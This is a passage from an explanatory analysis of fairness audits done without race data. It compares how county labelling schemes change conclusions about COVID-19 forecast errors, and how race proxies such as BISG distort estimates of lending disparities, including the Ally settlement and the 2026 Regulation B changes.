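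### White counties and all the others

Gursoy and Kakadiaris mainly wanted to introduce error parity as a fairness test, and used COVID-19 forecasts to demonstrate it. They called a county White if its share of non-Hispanic White residents exceeded the national share, which was just under 60%. This made 2,494 counties White and 648 Non-White.

This rule labels a county that is 55% White as Non-White. White residents seem to be the largest group in roughly 390 of the 648 Non-White counties. This estimate subtracts the 259 counties that Awasthi and colleagues, who label each county by its largest group, count as Black, Hispanic or Asian. It is approximate because the two papers cover slightly different sets of counties.

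The demonstration covered weekly case forecasts for 2021 from four individual models and an ensemble, which combines forecasts from several teams. The auditors first tested whether the two sets of counties had the same distribution of errors, and found that the distributions differed for all five sets of forecasts. They then looked for the source of the difference by shuffling the county labels 100,000 times and counting how often random labels produced a gap as large as the real one.

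| Forecast | Mean error, White | Mean error, Non-White | Standard deviation, White | Standard deviation, Non-White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia University | −9% | −6% | 40 | 46 |
| Facebook | −30% | −16% | 39 | 46 |
| Johns Hopkins | 0% | 6% | 59 | 112 |
| University of Virginia | 0% | 3% | 55 | 66 |
| Ensemble | −10% | −6% | 33 | 36 |

The ensemble predicted too few cases in both sets of counties, by 10% on average in White counties and 6% in Non-White ones. The mean error was significantly lower in White counties for all five forecasts. Gursoy and Kakadiaris conclude that the forecasts relatively underestimated the risk in White counties and were less consistent in Non-White ones. It is hard to say from these results which counties were worse off. The ensemble's average error was larger in White counties, but its errors varied more in Non-White ones. The Johns Hopkins and University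 of Virginia forecasts had an average error of zero in White counties but were too high on average in Non-White ones. An underestimate could leave a county with fewer medical resources, or spare it some restrictions. Gursoy and Kakadiaris leave these implications to health policy experts, and describe the case study as a motivation for further research rather than conclusive evidence.

Part of the gap may come from a data filter. Every county-week with fewer than 100 actual cases was excluded, because percentage errors are unstable when counts are small. Consider a county that usually has about 80 cases a week and whose forecast is always 80. It enters the analysis only when cases reach 100 or more, so all its recorded errors are −20% or worse. This mainly affects small counties, which tend to be Whiter. The average county is about 76% White but the country is less than 60% White, so larger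 counties must tend to have smaller White shares. The filter could therefore make forecasts look too low more often in White counties even if the forecasters did equally well everywhere.

The two-way split also merges groups for which forecast accuracy may differ. If forecasts were worse in Hispanic counties and better in Asian ones, as the Hub audit later suggested, the two differences would partly cancel out in a single Non-White category.

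### The same forecasts under two labels

Smolyak and colleagues asked whether models that forecast COVID-19 cases become more or less fair when they learn from corrected case counts instead of official ones. Official counts missed many infections, especially early in the pandemic when tests were scarce, and researchers had developed ways to estimate the true numbers. The team ran every comparison under both majority and plurality labels, so their audit also provides a direct test of the labels.

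The team's majority rule labels counties without a majority "Non-White" instead of dropping them. A county that is 40% White, 30% Black and 30% Hispanic is Non-White under the majority rule and White under the plurality rule. The Black and Asian categories include people who also report another race, and Hispanic includes people of any race, but White covers only people who are White alone and not Hispanic.

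The second correction method estimates earlier cases from deaths. If 1% of known cases are fatal in a country with widespread testing, ten deaths imply about 1,000 earlier cases. The method takes its fatality rate from South Korea and adjusts it for the age of each US county's population. The auditors then forecast each county's cases from its counts on the previous three days, using official counts in one version and corrected counts in the other.

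They first applied this method to the period from 7 April to 22 May 2020, in the 226 counties that had recorded at least five deaths by 7 April. Eleven of these counties had a Black majority, and in 20 the largest group was Black. The next table gives p-values for the difference in error between Black and White counties. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two sets of counties had the same errors. The team counted any p-value below 0.05 as a sign of unfairness.

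| Days ahead | Majority label, official counts | Majority label, corrected counts | Plurality label, official counts | Plurality label, corrected counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.336 | 0.381 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.437 | 0.189 | 0.071 | 0.033 |
| 14 | 0.818 | 0.419 | 0.107 | 0.072 |

An auditor using the majority label would conclude that next-day forecasts were equally accurate for Black and White counties, but an auditor using the plurality label would conclude that they were not. For week-ahead forecasts, the correction method makes no difference to fairness under the majority label, but it turns an acceptable accuracy gap into an unacceptable one under the plurality label.

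For forecasts one or two weeks ahead from official counts, the choice of label even changed whether Black counties had the better or the worse forecasts on average. Their accuracy equality ratio was below 1 under the majority label and above 1 under the plurality label.

The 11 majority-Black counties are all among the 20 plurality-Black counties, so the reversal must come from counties without a majority. When the team switched to the plurality label, it labeled nine of these 43 counties Black, six Hispanic, two Asian and 26 White. The average for Black counties had previously covered only 11, so the nine additional counties have a lot of influence on it.

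Both results should be treated with caution because the samples are so small. With 11 counties, the test has little power to detect a difference, so a p-value of 0.336 is weak evidence of equal accuracy. The team also ran 36 tests for this period alone and would expect one or two results below 0.05 by chance. When it repeated the analysis from 24 April to 15 June with 515 counties, 26 of them majority-Black and 39 plurality-Black, both labels showed a significant Black–White difference at every horizon. The disagreement over Black counties in the early period may therefore be largely due to small samples.

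The two labels still gave some conflicting results with a larger sample. In the later period, the correction made forecasts fairer for majority-Hispanic counties but slightly less fair for plurality-Hispanic ones, although neither change was statistically significant. A researcher deciding whether to use corrected counts could therefore reach a different conclusion depending on the label.

The first correction method, which estimates the trend in infections from both cases and deaths, allowed a much larger analysis of 1,933 counties, with a test period of September to November 2020. Forecasts from official counts now had significantly *lower* errors in Black counties than in White ones under both labels. For the corrected forecasts a week ahead, the labels still disagreed, but their results were similar and fell on opposite sides of the significance cut-off. The difference from White counties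 was not significant for majority-Black counties (p = 0.091) and just significant for plurality-Black ones (p = 0.049).

### The Forecast Hub audit and its revision

The audit by Abrar and colleagues, the largest of the three, covers 36 of the Hub's forecasting models. The first version, from May 2024, assigned errors to groups using the majority label, the plurality label and a composition regression. Under all three schemes, forecasts were worse for Hispanic than for White populations. This agreement makes the Hispanic result the most credible in the audit, although the schemes share some weaknesses.

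Only the regression showed significantly lower errors for Asian populations than for White ones. Counties where Asian residents are the largest group also had lower average errors, but there are only about six such counties, too few for a reliable comparison. The regression can use small differences in the Asian share across all counties, but this assumes that those differences reflect how well forecasts work for Asian residents.

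The result for Black counties requires a small calculation. The first version reports how much higher the average loss was in Hispanic counties than in White ones and in Black ones. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives the difference between Black and White counties. In cases per 100,000 residents:

| Difference in mean loss | Majority label | Plurality label |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic minus White | 6.6 | 5.9 |
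| Hispanic minus Black | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| Black minus White (derived) | 2.0 | 4.2 |

Black counties had higher errors than White counties under both labels, and the gap was twice as large under the plurality label. The Hispanic–White gap was nearly the same under both.

In April 2025 the journal *PLOS ONE* published a revision under the same title. In it, Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues (2025) base their main analysis of race and ethnicity on composition regression alone. They use forecasts from July 2020 to October 2022 for 3,067 counties. The model has the form

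expected √loss = exp(α + β₁ × Hispanic share + β₂ × Black share + β₃ × Asian share + controls)

with White as the reference group. The exponential of each β is a multiplier, which comes to 1.216 for Hispanic, 0.976 for Black and 0.515 for Asian. A multiplier above 1 means higher errors than for the White population.

In the first version's averages, Black-labelled counties had higher errors than White-labelled ones, but in the revised regression a larger Black share is associated with slightly lower errors. The change of scheme may not be the only reason, because the controls changed too. The revision adjusts for the share of residents aged 65 and over, for rates of asthma, obesity and chronic lung disease, and for the state. The auditors also took the square root of the losses and dropped the largest 1% of them.

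These adjustments change what the regression measures. Suppose that forecasts are equally poor in every county of a state with a large Black population. Black Americans would then have worse forecasts on average, but the regression would attribute the difference to the state. The adjustments are useful for finding out why forecasts fail, but less suitable for measuring how much error each group faces, because a bad forecast still affects a group when the state's reporting system is the cause.

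The 95% confidence interval for the small Black coefficient, 0.970 to 0.983, is also too narrow. The regression treats its roughly 1.5 million observations as independent, but they come from only 3,067 counties, each of which appears about 500 times with the same racial composition.

The average also hides large changes over time. Abrar and colleagues split the pandemic into seven phases and found that the estimated error for Black populations ranged from 113% above the White level in the first phase to 42.5% below it in the fifth. The Hispanic estimate ranged from 102% above the White level to 8% below it. The Hispanic estimate also fell from 30% above the White level for one-week forecasts to 17% above it for four-week forecasts. Errors for Black populations were 6.8% higher than for White populations in models without data on people's movements, but 5.1% lower in models with such data.

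### What the 21.6% refers to

The revision interprets the Hispanic multiplier of 1.216 as a 21.6% increase in error for every additional percentage point of Hispanic population. This cannot be right, because the increases would compound. A county with a Hispanic share 50 points higher would have an error more than 17,000 times as large (1.216⁵⁰, a calculation not in the paper), and the real differences between counties are far smaller.

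The figures make sense if the regression measured population shares from 0 to 1. The multiplier then compares a county with no Hispanic residents to one where everybody is Hispanic. It also applies to the square root of the loss, so it has to be squared to give an approximate effect on the loss itself. (The result is approximate because the square of an average is not the average of the squares.)

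| Group | Published multiplier, for √loss | Loss, 100% share compared with 0% | Loss, share 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 1.216 | about 48% higher | about 4% higher |
| Black | 0.976 | about 5% lower | about 0.5% lower |
| Asian | 0.515 | about 73% lower | about 12% lower |

Under this reading, an extra percentage point of Hispanic population is associated with a loss about 0.4% higher. The disparity between counties with very different populations is still substantial, but far smaller than the paper's wording implies. No county is 100% Asian, and half of the counties in the audit are less than 0.7% Asian, so the figure for a 100% Asian share extrapolates far beyond nearly all of the data.

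The revision still uses plurality labels, along with the accuracy equality ratio, in a dashboard that Abrar and colleagues designed to let officials compare individual forecasting models. In one example, a model from Iowa State University has a median ratio of 1.588 for Hispanic counties, and another model has 1.280. An official who looked up Black counties on the dashboard could see a disparity in the opposite direction from the paper's regression, because the two use different schemes and only the regression has controls.

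### One group, several answers

The estimates for Black populations show how little agreement there is. The table covers forecasts from official case counts.

| Analysis | Scheme | Black errors compared with White errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smolyak and colleagues, spring 2020, 226 counties | Majority label | Lower one and two weeks ahead, not significant |
| Same forecasts | Plurality label | Higher, significant only one day ahead |
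| Smolyak and colleagues, autumn 2020, 1,933 counties | Majority and plurality labels | Lower |
| Abrar and colleagues, 2024 version | Majority and plurality labels | Higher |
| Abrar and colleagues, 2025 revision | Composition regression with controls | Slightly lower |
| Awasthi and colleagues, autumn 2020 | Plurality label | 76% lower |

The assignment scheme explains only some of this variation. The first two rows differ only in the scheme, but the others also differ in period, forecasting model and choice of counties. Timing seems to matter a great deal, since both analyses of autumn 2020 found much lower errors in Black counties. An auditor who reports a single figure for the whole pandemic averages over periods with opposite disparities.

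Awasthi and colleagues went beyond measurement and tried to remove the disparity. During training, their method regresses the forecasting errors on the racial composition of the counties. Where it finds a significant association, it adds a penalty in proportion to the group's share. They then judged the result with plurality labels (which they call majority labels). The ratio of errors in Black and Asian counties to those in White counties moved closer to 1, but only because errors rose by a larger percentage in Black and Asian counties:

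| Mean loss per 1,000 residents | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.48 | 1.74 |
| Black | 0.60 | 1.02 |
| Hispanic | 2.78 | 3.60 |
| White | 2.55 | 3.19 |

Forecasts became less accurate for every group. Black and Asian counties had started with the most accurate forecasts, so the method could satisfy error parity by making those forecasts worse. Health officials in those counties would probably not consider this an improvement. The paper acknowledges the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

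### Counting people instead of counties

Majority and plurality labels leave out members of a group who live in counties with another label, and a rough calculation shows how many this could be. The average county in the revised Hub audit is 8.88% Black, which across 3,067 counties is equivalent to 272 entirely Black counties. Awasthi and colleagues label 127 counties Black. Even if every resident of those counties were Black, they would account for less than half of the total. The average Hispanic share of 9.88% is equivalent to 303 entirely Hispanic counties, and the 126 counties labelled Hispanic could account for at most 42% of that total. These limits give every county equal weight, as the labels do, so they are not shares of the national Black and Hispanic populations.

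Ignoring the size of counties can reverse a result. Consider three invented counties where all residents are Black or White:

| County | Population | Black share | Forecast error per 100,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 500,000 | 40% | 20 |
| Suburb | 200,000 | 10% | 30 |
| Rural | 20,000 | 60% | 40 |

Only the rural county gets the Black label. Its error is 40, and the average of the two White-labelled counties is 25, so the accuracy equality ratio is 1.6. But only 12,000 of the 232,000 Black residents live in the rural county, while 200,000 live in the city, which has the best forecast. Weighting each county's error by the number of residents in each group gives an average of 21.9 for Black residents and 24.0 for White residents. The ratio falls to 0.91, which means Black residents have slightly better forecasts than White residents.

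Composition regression has the same problem if it counts each county once. In this example it estimates an error of 40 for Black residents and 24.2 for White residents, close to the label's estimates. The regression uses all three counties, but the rural county has as much influence as the city.

The average over residents is a form of proportional weighting. It is exact here because all residents of a county share one forecast and therefore one error. An auditor with correct population figures can therefore calculate the true average forecast error for Black or Hispanic residents.

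None of the three audits uses this average, although it requires only the forecasts, the case counts and the census. Abrar and colleagues left American Indians and Alaska Natives out of their regression because these groups make up less than 1% of the population in 79% of counties, which leaves little variation to analyse. An average over residents does not need such variation, so it would cover these groups too.

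An auditor may still have reason to count each county once. County health departments make their own decisions, and the auditor may want to know whether departments that serve mostly Black populations receive worse forecasts. For that question, a small department matters as much as a large one, and a majority label describes the relevant places reasonably well. The plurality label is harder to defend, because it can label a county with a group that most of its residents do not belong to. With either label, the result does not describe the experience of Black Americans in general.

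### The error in forecasting a group's own cases

An auditor might instead want to know how well forecasters predicted the number of cases *among* Hispanic residents, but no assignment scheme can recover that from the errors in county forecasts.

Suppose a forecaster predicts 100 cases in a county where half of the residents are Hispanic and half are White. The county then has 100 cases, 80 among Hispanic residents and 20 among White residents. The county error is zero, so the forecast counts as perfect for both groups under every scheme. But if the forecaster had expected 50 cases in each group, the prediction would have been 30 too low for Hispanic residents and 30 too high for White residents, and these errors would cancel out in the county total.

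Here even a group's true error is ambiguous, because the forecaster never predicted cases by group. An auditor could split the forecast by population, which gives each group 50 cases and an error of 30. If Hispanic residents had accounted for 80% of earlier cases, the auditor could instead split it 80 to 20 and find no error. The groups' absolute errors must add up to at least the county's absolute error, so county data provide a lower limit on the total, but they don't provide a useful upper limit.

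The quantity that matters depends on the decision the forecast informs. A stay-at-home order applies to the whole county, so an error in the county total that delays the order affects residents of all groups. The average over residents is then the natural measure, although the consequences of the error may differ between groups. Officials deciding how many tests to send to clinics in Hispanic neighbourhoods need to know about cases among Hispanic residents, and an accurate county total may be of little help.

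Answering the second question would require better records, and forecasters would also have to publish predictions by group. These audits all measure errors against reported cases, except where Smolyak's team used corrected counts. Abrar and colleagues note that some Latino communities had less access to testing. Where tests miss many infections, a model can predict the reported number perfectly and still badly underestimate the outbreak, so a community with poor testing can appear to have a good forecast.

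## Mortgages and car loans

US mortgage lenders must record applicants' race, but car lenders generally may not. A public file based on the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 lists each mortgage application with the applicant's race and ethnicity, income, census tract and the lender's decision, but no names. Researchers can set the race column aside, estimate the gap in approval rates with a proxy, and compare the estimate with the true gap. These tests help judge the proxies that regulators have used on car loans, where no such check is possible.

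The comparison is limited because people who apply for mortgages differ from people who finance a car, and because the tests below measure approvals, whereas the best-known car loan case was about interest rates.

### The Ally settlement

In December 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Justice Department reached a $98 million settlement with Ally, a large car lender. The agencies alleged that Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander borrowers had paid more for their loans than White borrowers. $80 million was for borrowers and the rest was a penalty.

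Ally lent through car dealers. It set a minimum interest rate for each customer, and the dealer could add a markup and keep part of the extra interest. The dealer met the customer in person, but the loan records did not include race, so the Bureau estimated it with BISG.

Critics complained that the Bureau accused lenders of discrimination without explaining how it determined borrowers' race, as Auto Finance News' *CFPB Publishes Methodology For Determining Race* reported. The Bureau responded in September 2014 with a white paper, the CFPB's *Using Publicly Available Information to Proxy for Unidentified Race and Ethnicity* (2014). According to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2014), the paper assessed BISG on a sample of mortgage applicants whose race was on record and argued that earlier research also supported the method. The Bureau also released its code in the CFPB's *proxy-methodology*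 repository, but said it might alter the method in particular analyses. Lenders could therefore reproduce the standard calculation, but not necessarily the one used in their own cases.

The Bureau preferred to use the probabilities themselves rather than label borrowers with a cut-off. A cut-off can label everybody in a neighbourhood or nobody, as it did in the invented town, whereas correct probabilities add up to roughly the right number of people in each group. RATA Associates' *BISG Proxy Methodology* (2026) reports that in the Bureau's own test, the summed probabilities overestimated the number of Hispanic applicants by only 4%. RATA, which sells compliance services to lenders, considers treating the probabilities as labels the most consequential mistake in using BISG.

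Even when the count is accurate, the estimated disparity may not be, because it also depends on how an analyst uses the probabilities. The analyst can use proportional weighting or regress each borrower's interest rate on the probabilities. The regression follows the same idea as composition regression, with a person's probability in place of an area's population share. As the worked example showed, the two methods can give very different gaps from the same data.

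### Deciding whom to pay

The Bureau also had to decide which borrowers should get the money. In *The Problems In CFPB Process For Identifying Race* (2016), the consultancy Edgeworth Economics predicted that the Bureau would send payment packages to many borrowers who were not Black, Hispanic or Asian. It also noted that BISG relied on data from the 2000 census, which were more than a decade old by the time of the settlement.

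The prediction was reasonable, because any rule for choosing individuals makes errors, even if the total is right. Suppose 1,000 borrowers each have a 73% probability of being Black, like the person in the earlier BISG example. If the Bureau pays all of them, about 270 payments go to people who are not Black. If it pays none, about 730 Black borrowers miss out. It could pay everyone 73% of the average overcharge, but then every Black borrower would receive too little and the others would still receive money.

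The Bureau could also ask recipients to confirm their race. This would correct many labels, but it relies on honest answers from people who stand to gain money. Staff of the House Financial Services Committee wrote three hostile reports entitled *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy*. The first, from November 2015, called the Bureau's approach "junk science". The second took up the risk of false answers, and its subtitle said the Bureau had "removed anti-fraud safeguards to achieve political goals". The third, from January 2017, attacked the Bureau's legal case against car lenders. In 2018 Congress repealed the Bureau's guidance on lending through car dealers.

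BISG's errors can be measured wherever people have stated their race, so "junk science" is a poor description of it as a way to predict race. The more serious criticism is that a good prediction of race can still produce a bad estimate of discrimination. The Bureau could not answer this criticism by showing, in its white paper, that BISG predicted race well.

### Tests with known race

Arthur Baines and Marsha Courchane published a study of proxies and the car loan market in 2014. For mortgages, *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies* (Zhang, 2018) compared four methods: location alone, surname alone, BISG, and a simpler combination of location and surname. Zhang, who worked for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, found that BISG predicted applicants' reported race best. According to *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected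 Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019), both studies also found that audits with assigned race tend to overestimate the true disparity.

Chen and colleagues, whose two invented lenders appeared in the worked example, wanted to know why. They used about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 and classified each as approved or denied. The public file has no surnames, so they used the racial and ethnic make-up of the adult population in each applicant's census tract as a proxy. One tract in Autauga County, Alabama, was 86% White, 10% Black, 2% Hispanic and 1% Asian or Pacific Islander, so every applicant from that tract received those four probabilities.

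They then estimated approval rates with proportional weighting and with threshold rules at 50%, 80% and 90%. The threshold rules overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and more so at higher cut-offs. These rules gave accurate approval rates for White applicants but underestimated those for Black and Hispanic applicants. Proportional weighting understated the gaps.

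Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% also increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. The remaining applicants all lived in tracts where one group made up more than 90% of adults, so an audit with the 90% cut-off compares Black applicants from almost entirely Black tracts with White applicants from almost entirely White ones.

For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, the threshold rules sometimes overstated and sometimes understated the gap with White applicants. Weighting understated it only slightly. Chen and colleagues attribute this to more mixed neighbourhoods and a smaller economic gap. A correction that worked for one group might therefore not work for another.

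### Why a threshold rule exaggerates

A threshold rule gives a group's label to some people outside the group and misses some people in it, either by dropping them or by giving them another label. Each error matters only if the people affected have different approval rates from the members the rule labels correctly.

Let e be the fraction of people with the group's label who do not belong to it, and m the fraction of the group's members whom the rule misses. Let L be the approval rate of the correctly labelled members. Then

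estimated rate = L + e × Δ₁
true rate = L + m × Δ₂
bias = e × Δ₁ − m × Δ₂

Here Δ₁ is the approval rate of the wrongly labelled people minus L, which compares different groups in the same kind of area. Δ₂ is the approval rate of the missed members minus L, which compares members of the same group in different kinds of area. Chen and colleagues write the bias with three coefficients, but their formula simplifies to this one.

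An invented example shows how the two terms interact. A lender receives 1,000 applications from each of three tracts:

| Tract | Black applicants | White applicants | Approval rate, Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly Black | 900 | 100 | 60% |
| Mixed | 600 | 400 | 70% |
| Mostly White | 100 | 900 | 80% |

Suppose the lender's approval rate is 10 percentage points higher for White applicants than for Black applicants in every tract. The true overall approval rates are 65% for Black applicants and 85.7% for White applicants, a gap of 20.7 points.

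With a cut-off of 80%, the auditor labels the first tract Black and the third White, and drops the mixed one. Of the people labelled Black, 10% are White, and their higher approval rate raises the estimated Black approval rate by 1 point. But the rule misses 44% of Black applicants. Those applicants have an approval rate 11.4 points higher than the Black applicants it labels correctly, so missing them lowers the estimate by 5 points. The auditor therefore reports a Black approval rate of 61%, 4 points too low.

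With a cut-off of 50%, the mixed tract also counts as Black. The rule now misses only 6% of Black applicants, which lowers the estimate by 1 point. But a quarter of the people labelled Black are White, which raises it by 3.5 points. The estimate is therefore 67.5%, which is 2.5 points too high.

The estimated White approval rate is 89% with either cut-off, which is 3.3 points too high. With the lower cut-off, both groups' estimates are too high, so most of the error cancels when the auditor subtracts one from the other. The reported gap is 21.5 points, close to the true 20.7.

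This agreement depends on how the lender treats Black and White applicants in the same tract. The next table keeps the Black approval rates fixed and varies how far the White rate exceeds the Black rate within each tract. All gaps are in percentage points.

| White lead over Black neighbours | True gap | 80% cut-off | 50% cut-off | Proportional weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 10.7 |
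| 10 | 20.7 | 28.0 | 21.5 | 15.1 |
| 20 | 30.7 | 36.0 | 28.0 | 19.5 |

The 50% cut-off overstates the gap for the first lender, is nearly right for the second and understates it for the third. An auditor without race data does not know which of these cases applies, so a lower cut-off is not a better method, even though it comes closer to the truth in all three rows. Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the real mortgage data, where the error was smaller at 50% because two opposing errors happened to offset each other.

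In those data, Black and Hispanic applicants had lower approval rates in tracts where their group was above the cut-off than elsewhere. This made their estimated approval rates too low, especially at high cut-offs, which miss more people. White applicants in the same tracts did better than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, which pulled the estimates back up. Since BISG also uses location, Chen and colleagues think differences between areas largely explain why BISG exaggerated gaps in earlier studies.

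Weighting understated the gaps because most people in the mortgage data lived in tracts where White applicants had a higher approval rate than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. For Black and Hispanic applicants in this study, the true gap lay between the weighted estimate and the higher threshold estimate, but the two estimates are not reliable limits. In the last row of the table, both are below the true gap with a 50% cut-off.

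The mortgage results suggest that weighting would also understate a gap in car loans if dealers, who meet their customers, charge some of them more because of their race. This is only an inference, since nobody has comparable records of car buyers' race.

### What two datasets cannot determine

Kallus and colleagues, whose 2022 proof was discussed earlier, treat a fairness audit without race data as a problem of combining two datasets. The lender's file contains decisions and proxies for race, such as surname and postcode, but not race itself. The census contains race and the same proxies, but nothing links a person in one file to the same person in the other.

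For each combination of proxies, the auditor therefore knows the overall approval rate and the groups' shares, but not each group's approval rate. More data make the known figures more precise but do not reveal the approval rate for each group.

The result is exact only if, for each combination of proxies, everyone belongs to the same group or everyone has the same outcome. If even a small part of the population is mixed in both respects, several different disparities fit the data equally well. An auditor can also get a single answer by making the assumption behind weighting, but Kallus and colleagues consider that assumption often unrealistic, because a few proxies such as surname and location are unlikely to capture everything that connects race with the outcome.

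Without that assumption, the auditor can calculate the lowest and highest disparity that fit both datasets. For two groups, this means applying the Duncan–Davis bounds separately to each set of people who share proxy values. The bounds are as narrow as the data allow, because every value inside them could be the true one.

Kallus and colleagues calculated such bounds for 14,903 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, a random sample of White, Black and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with incomes of up to $100,000. They used the applicants' county, income, or both as proxies. In comparisons of each group with the other two combined, all the bounds contained the true disparity but were too wide to rule out a disparity of zero. Sampling error contributed little to the width, so a larger sample would not have narrowed the bounds much.

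Better proxies for race would narrow the bounds on each group's approval rate. For example, if applicants with a given surname and address have a 97% probability of being Black, and the lender approves 80% of them, the approval rate for the Black applicants among them must lie between about 79% and 82%. In the mortgage test, county predicted race better than income did, and adding income to county barely narrowed the bounds. The public file has no surnames, so the test could not measure how much BISG would narrow them. Many surnames are common in more than one group, so a surname often leaves considerable doubt about a person's race.

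Proxies that predict the decision narrow the bounds as well. An automated credit model always makes the same decision for the same inputs. If an auditor knew the racial make-up of the people behind each combination of inputs, both the bounds and proportional weighting would give the exact disparity. Chen and colleagues confirmed this for weighting, using mortgage applicants' real incomes and race and simulated approvals that depended only on income. The census does not record race alongside credit scores, debts and the model's other inputs, and a dataset that does is hard to find.

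A third option is to add an assumption. Kallus and colleagues assumed that the relationship between race and approval changes only gradually with income, and made this assumption as strict as the data permitted. The resulting bounds suggested that White applicants had a higher approval rate than Black applicants or roughly the same one. It remained unclear how large any such difference was, and whether White applicants were approved more or less often than Asian or Pacific Islander applicants.

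Bounds can still lead to firm conclusions when the proxies are good. In a second test, Kallus and colleagues examined an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Their proxies were genetic variants, which are informative about both race and the right dose; mortgage auditors have no proxies of comparable quality. The bounds showed that the algorithm was less likely to recommend a high dose to Asian patients who needed one than to White patients who did.

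The mortgage test also covers only the simplest measure of fairness. A regulator may want to compare approval rates among people who would have repaid the loan, but the public mortgage file doesn't record defaults, and nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

### Using the decision to estimate race

BISG gives two people with the same surname and address the same probabilities, even if the lender approved one and denied the other. But if the lender denies Black applicants more often, a denial is evidence about the applicant's race. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues use this evidence in what they call contextual proxies (*Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, 2024).

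The eleven applicants from the first section show how this works. Eight are Black and three White, and the lender refuses four of the Black applicants and nobody else. BISG gives each of them a 73% probability of being Black, so weighting finds no gap. A perfect contextual proxy would put the share of Black applicants at 100% among the four refused and at 4/7, or 57%, among the seven approved. The Black refusal rate is then

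(4 × 100%) ÷ (4 × 100% + 7 × 57%) = 4 ÷ 8 = 50%

which is correct. The same calculation gives White applicants a refusal rate of zero, also correct.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues prove that this estimator is unbiased if the proxy is *mean consistent*, meaning that its average probability for each group among approved applicants equals the group's real share of approved applicants, and likewise for denied applicants. The proxy can still be wrong about individuals. BISG can have the right average over all applicants and fail this condition, because its errors among approved applicants can offset those among denied ones. When a proxy is not quite mean consistent, the bias is more severe for small groups and when the lender approves most applicants.

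They propose two ways to build such a proxy. The first updates census counts for each area with records that include both race and the outcome, then adds surnames as BISG does. It assumes that surnames are unrelated to both place and outcome once race is known. The second feeds the BISG probabilities, the decision and other characteristics into a standard machine learning model that predicts race.

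They tested the second method on 1,459,501 mortgage records from Delaware, Maryland, New York, Pennsylvania and Virginia. They trained the model on 70% of the records and used it to make predictions for the rest. Besides the decision, it used the applicant's income, the loan amount and the lender's reason for any denial. For all four groups in the test, its estimated approval rates were more accurate than those from weighting, which was especially inaccurate for Black and Hispanic applicants. As in the other tests on public mortgage data, neither method had surnames.

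The improvement is impressive, but it depends on about a million training records with known race from the same lending market. An auditor with that many records could calculate the gap directly from them. Contextual proxies are more useful when race is known for a small but representative sample.

They are much riskier when the training records come from elsewhere. Suppose an auditor trains the proxy on the records of a race-blind lender with the same mix of applicants. Black applicants make up 73% of both its approvals and its refusals, so a refusal gives the proxy no information about race. Applied to the eleven applicants, the proxy gives both groups a refusal rate of 36% and hides the discrimination. If the auditor instead trains it on the discriminatory lender's records, the proxy will show discrimination at a race-blind lender that also refuses four applicants out of eleven. In both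 cases the auditor attributes the training lender's disparity to the lender under audit.

An auditor therefore cannot safely train a contextual proxy on mortgages and use it on car loans. The auditor does not know the racial make-up of approved and denied car loan applicants. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues suggest that companies collect race from customers after making their decisions, which would provide training data without letting race influence those decisions. But the customers who answer may not be typical, as LinkedIn feared with its survey.

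### The law since 2025

Most of these methods measure gaps in outcomes, whatever the lender intended, so they are most relevant to *disparate impact*, the legal theory that a neutral policy can be discriminatory if it harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of their race. According to a legal commentary on JD Supra, US regulators used to look for both in car lending and expected lenders to test their own loans with proxies.

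In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. A year later the CFPB removed it from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The new rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 21 July 2026. The regulation had referred to an "effects test" since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* by the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change.

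The Bureau now argues that the Act's wording does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The ban on disparate treatment remains, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability*. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the rule. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that even before the rule took effect, the Bureau had told Congress that its examiners no longer used disparate impact and were looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

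An investigation like the one into Ally is therefore unlikely under the Bureau's current policy. Direct evidence might be an email in which a manager tells staff to charge Black customers more. Regulators can find that without BISG, but if they relied on direct evidence alone, they would miss a pattern that emerges from thousands of separate dealer decisions.

Courts may still reject the Bureau's reading of the Act. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued to overturn the changes (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

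The change has more serious consequences for car loans than for mortgages, because the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 2015, also protects mortgage borrowers but does not cover car loans. Data on small-business lending should improve. Lenders must comply with a rule on this data from January 2028, according to the CFPB, and the underlying statute requires them to ask about the race of a business's owners. Researchers could then test proxies on a second type of loan.

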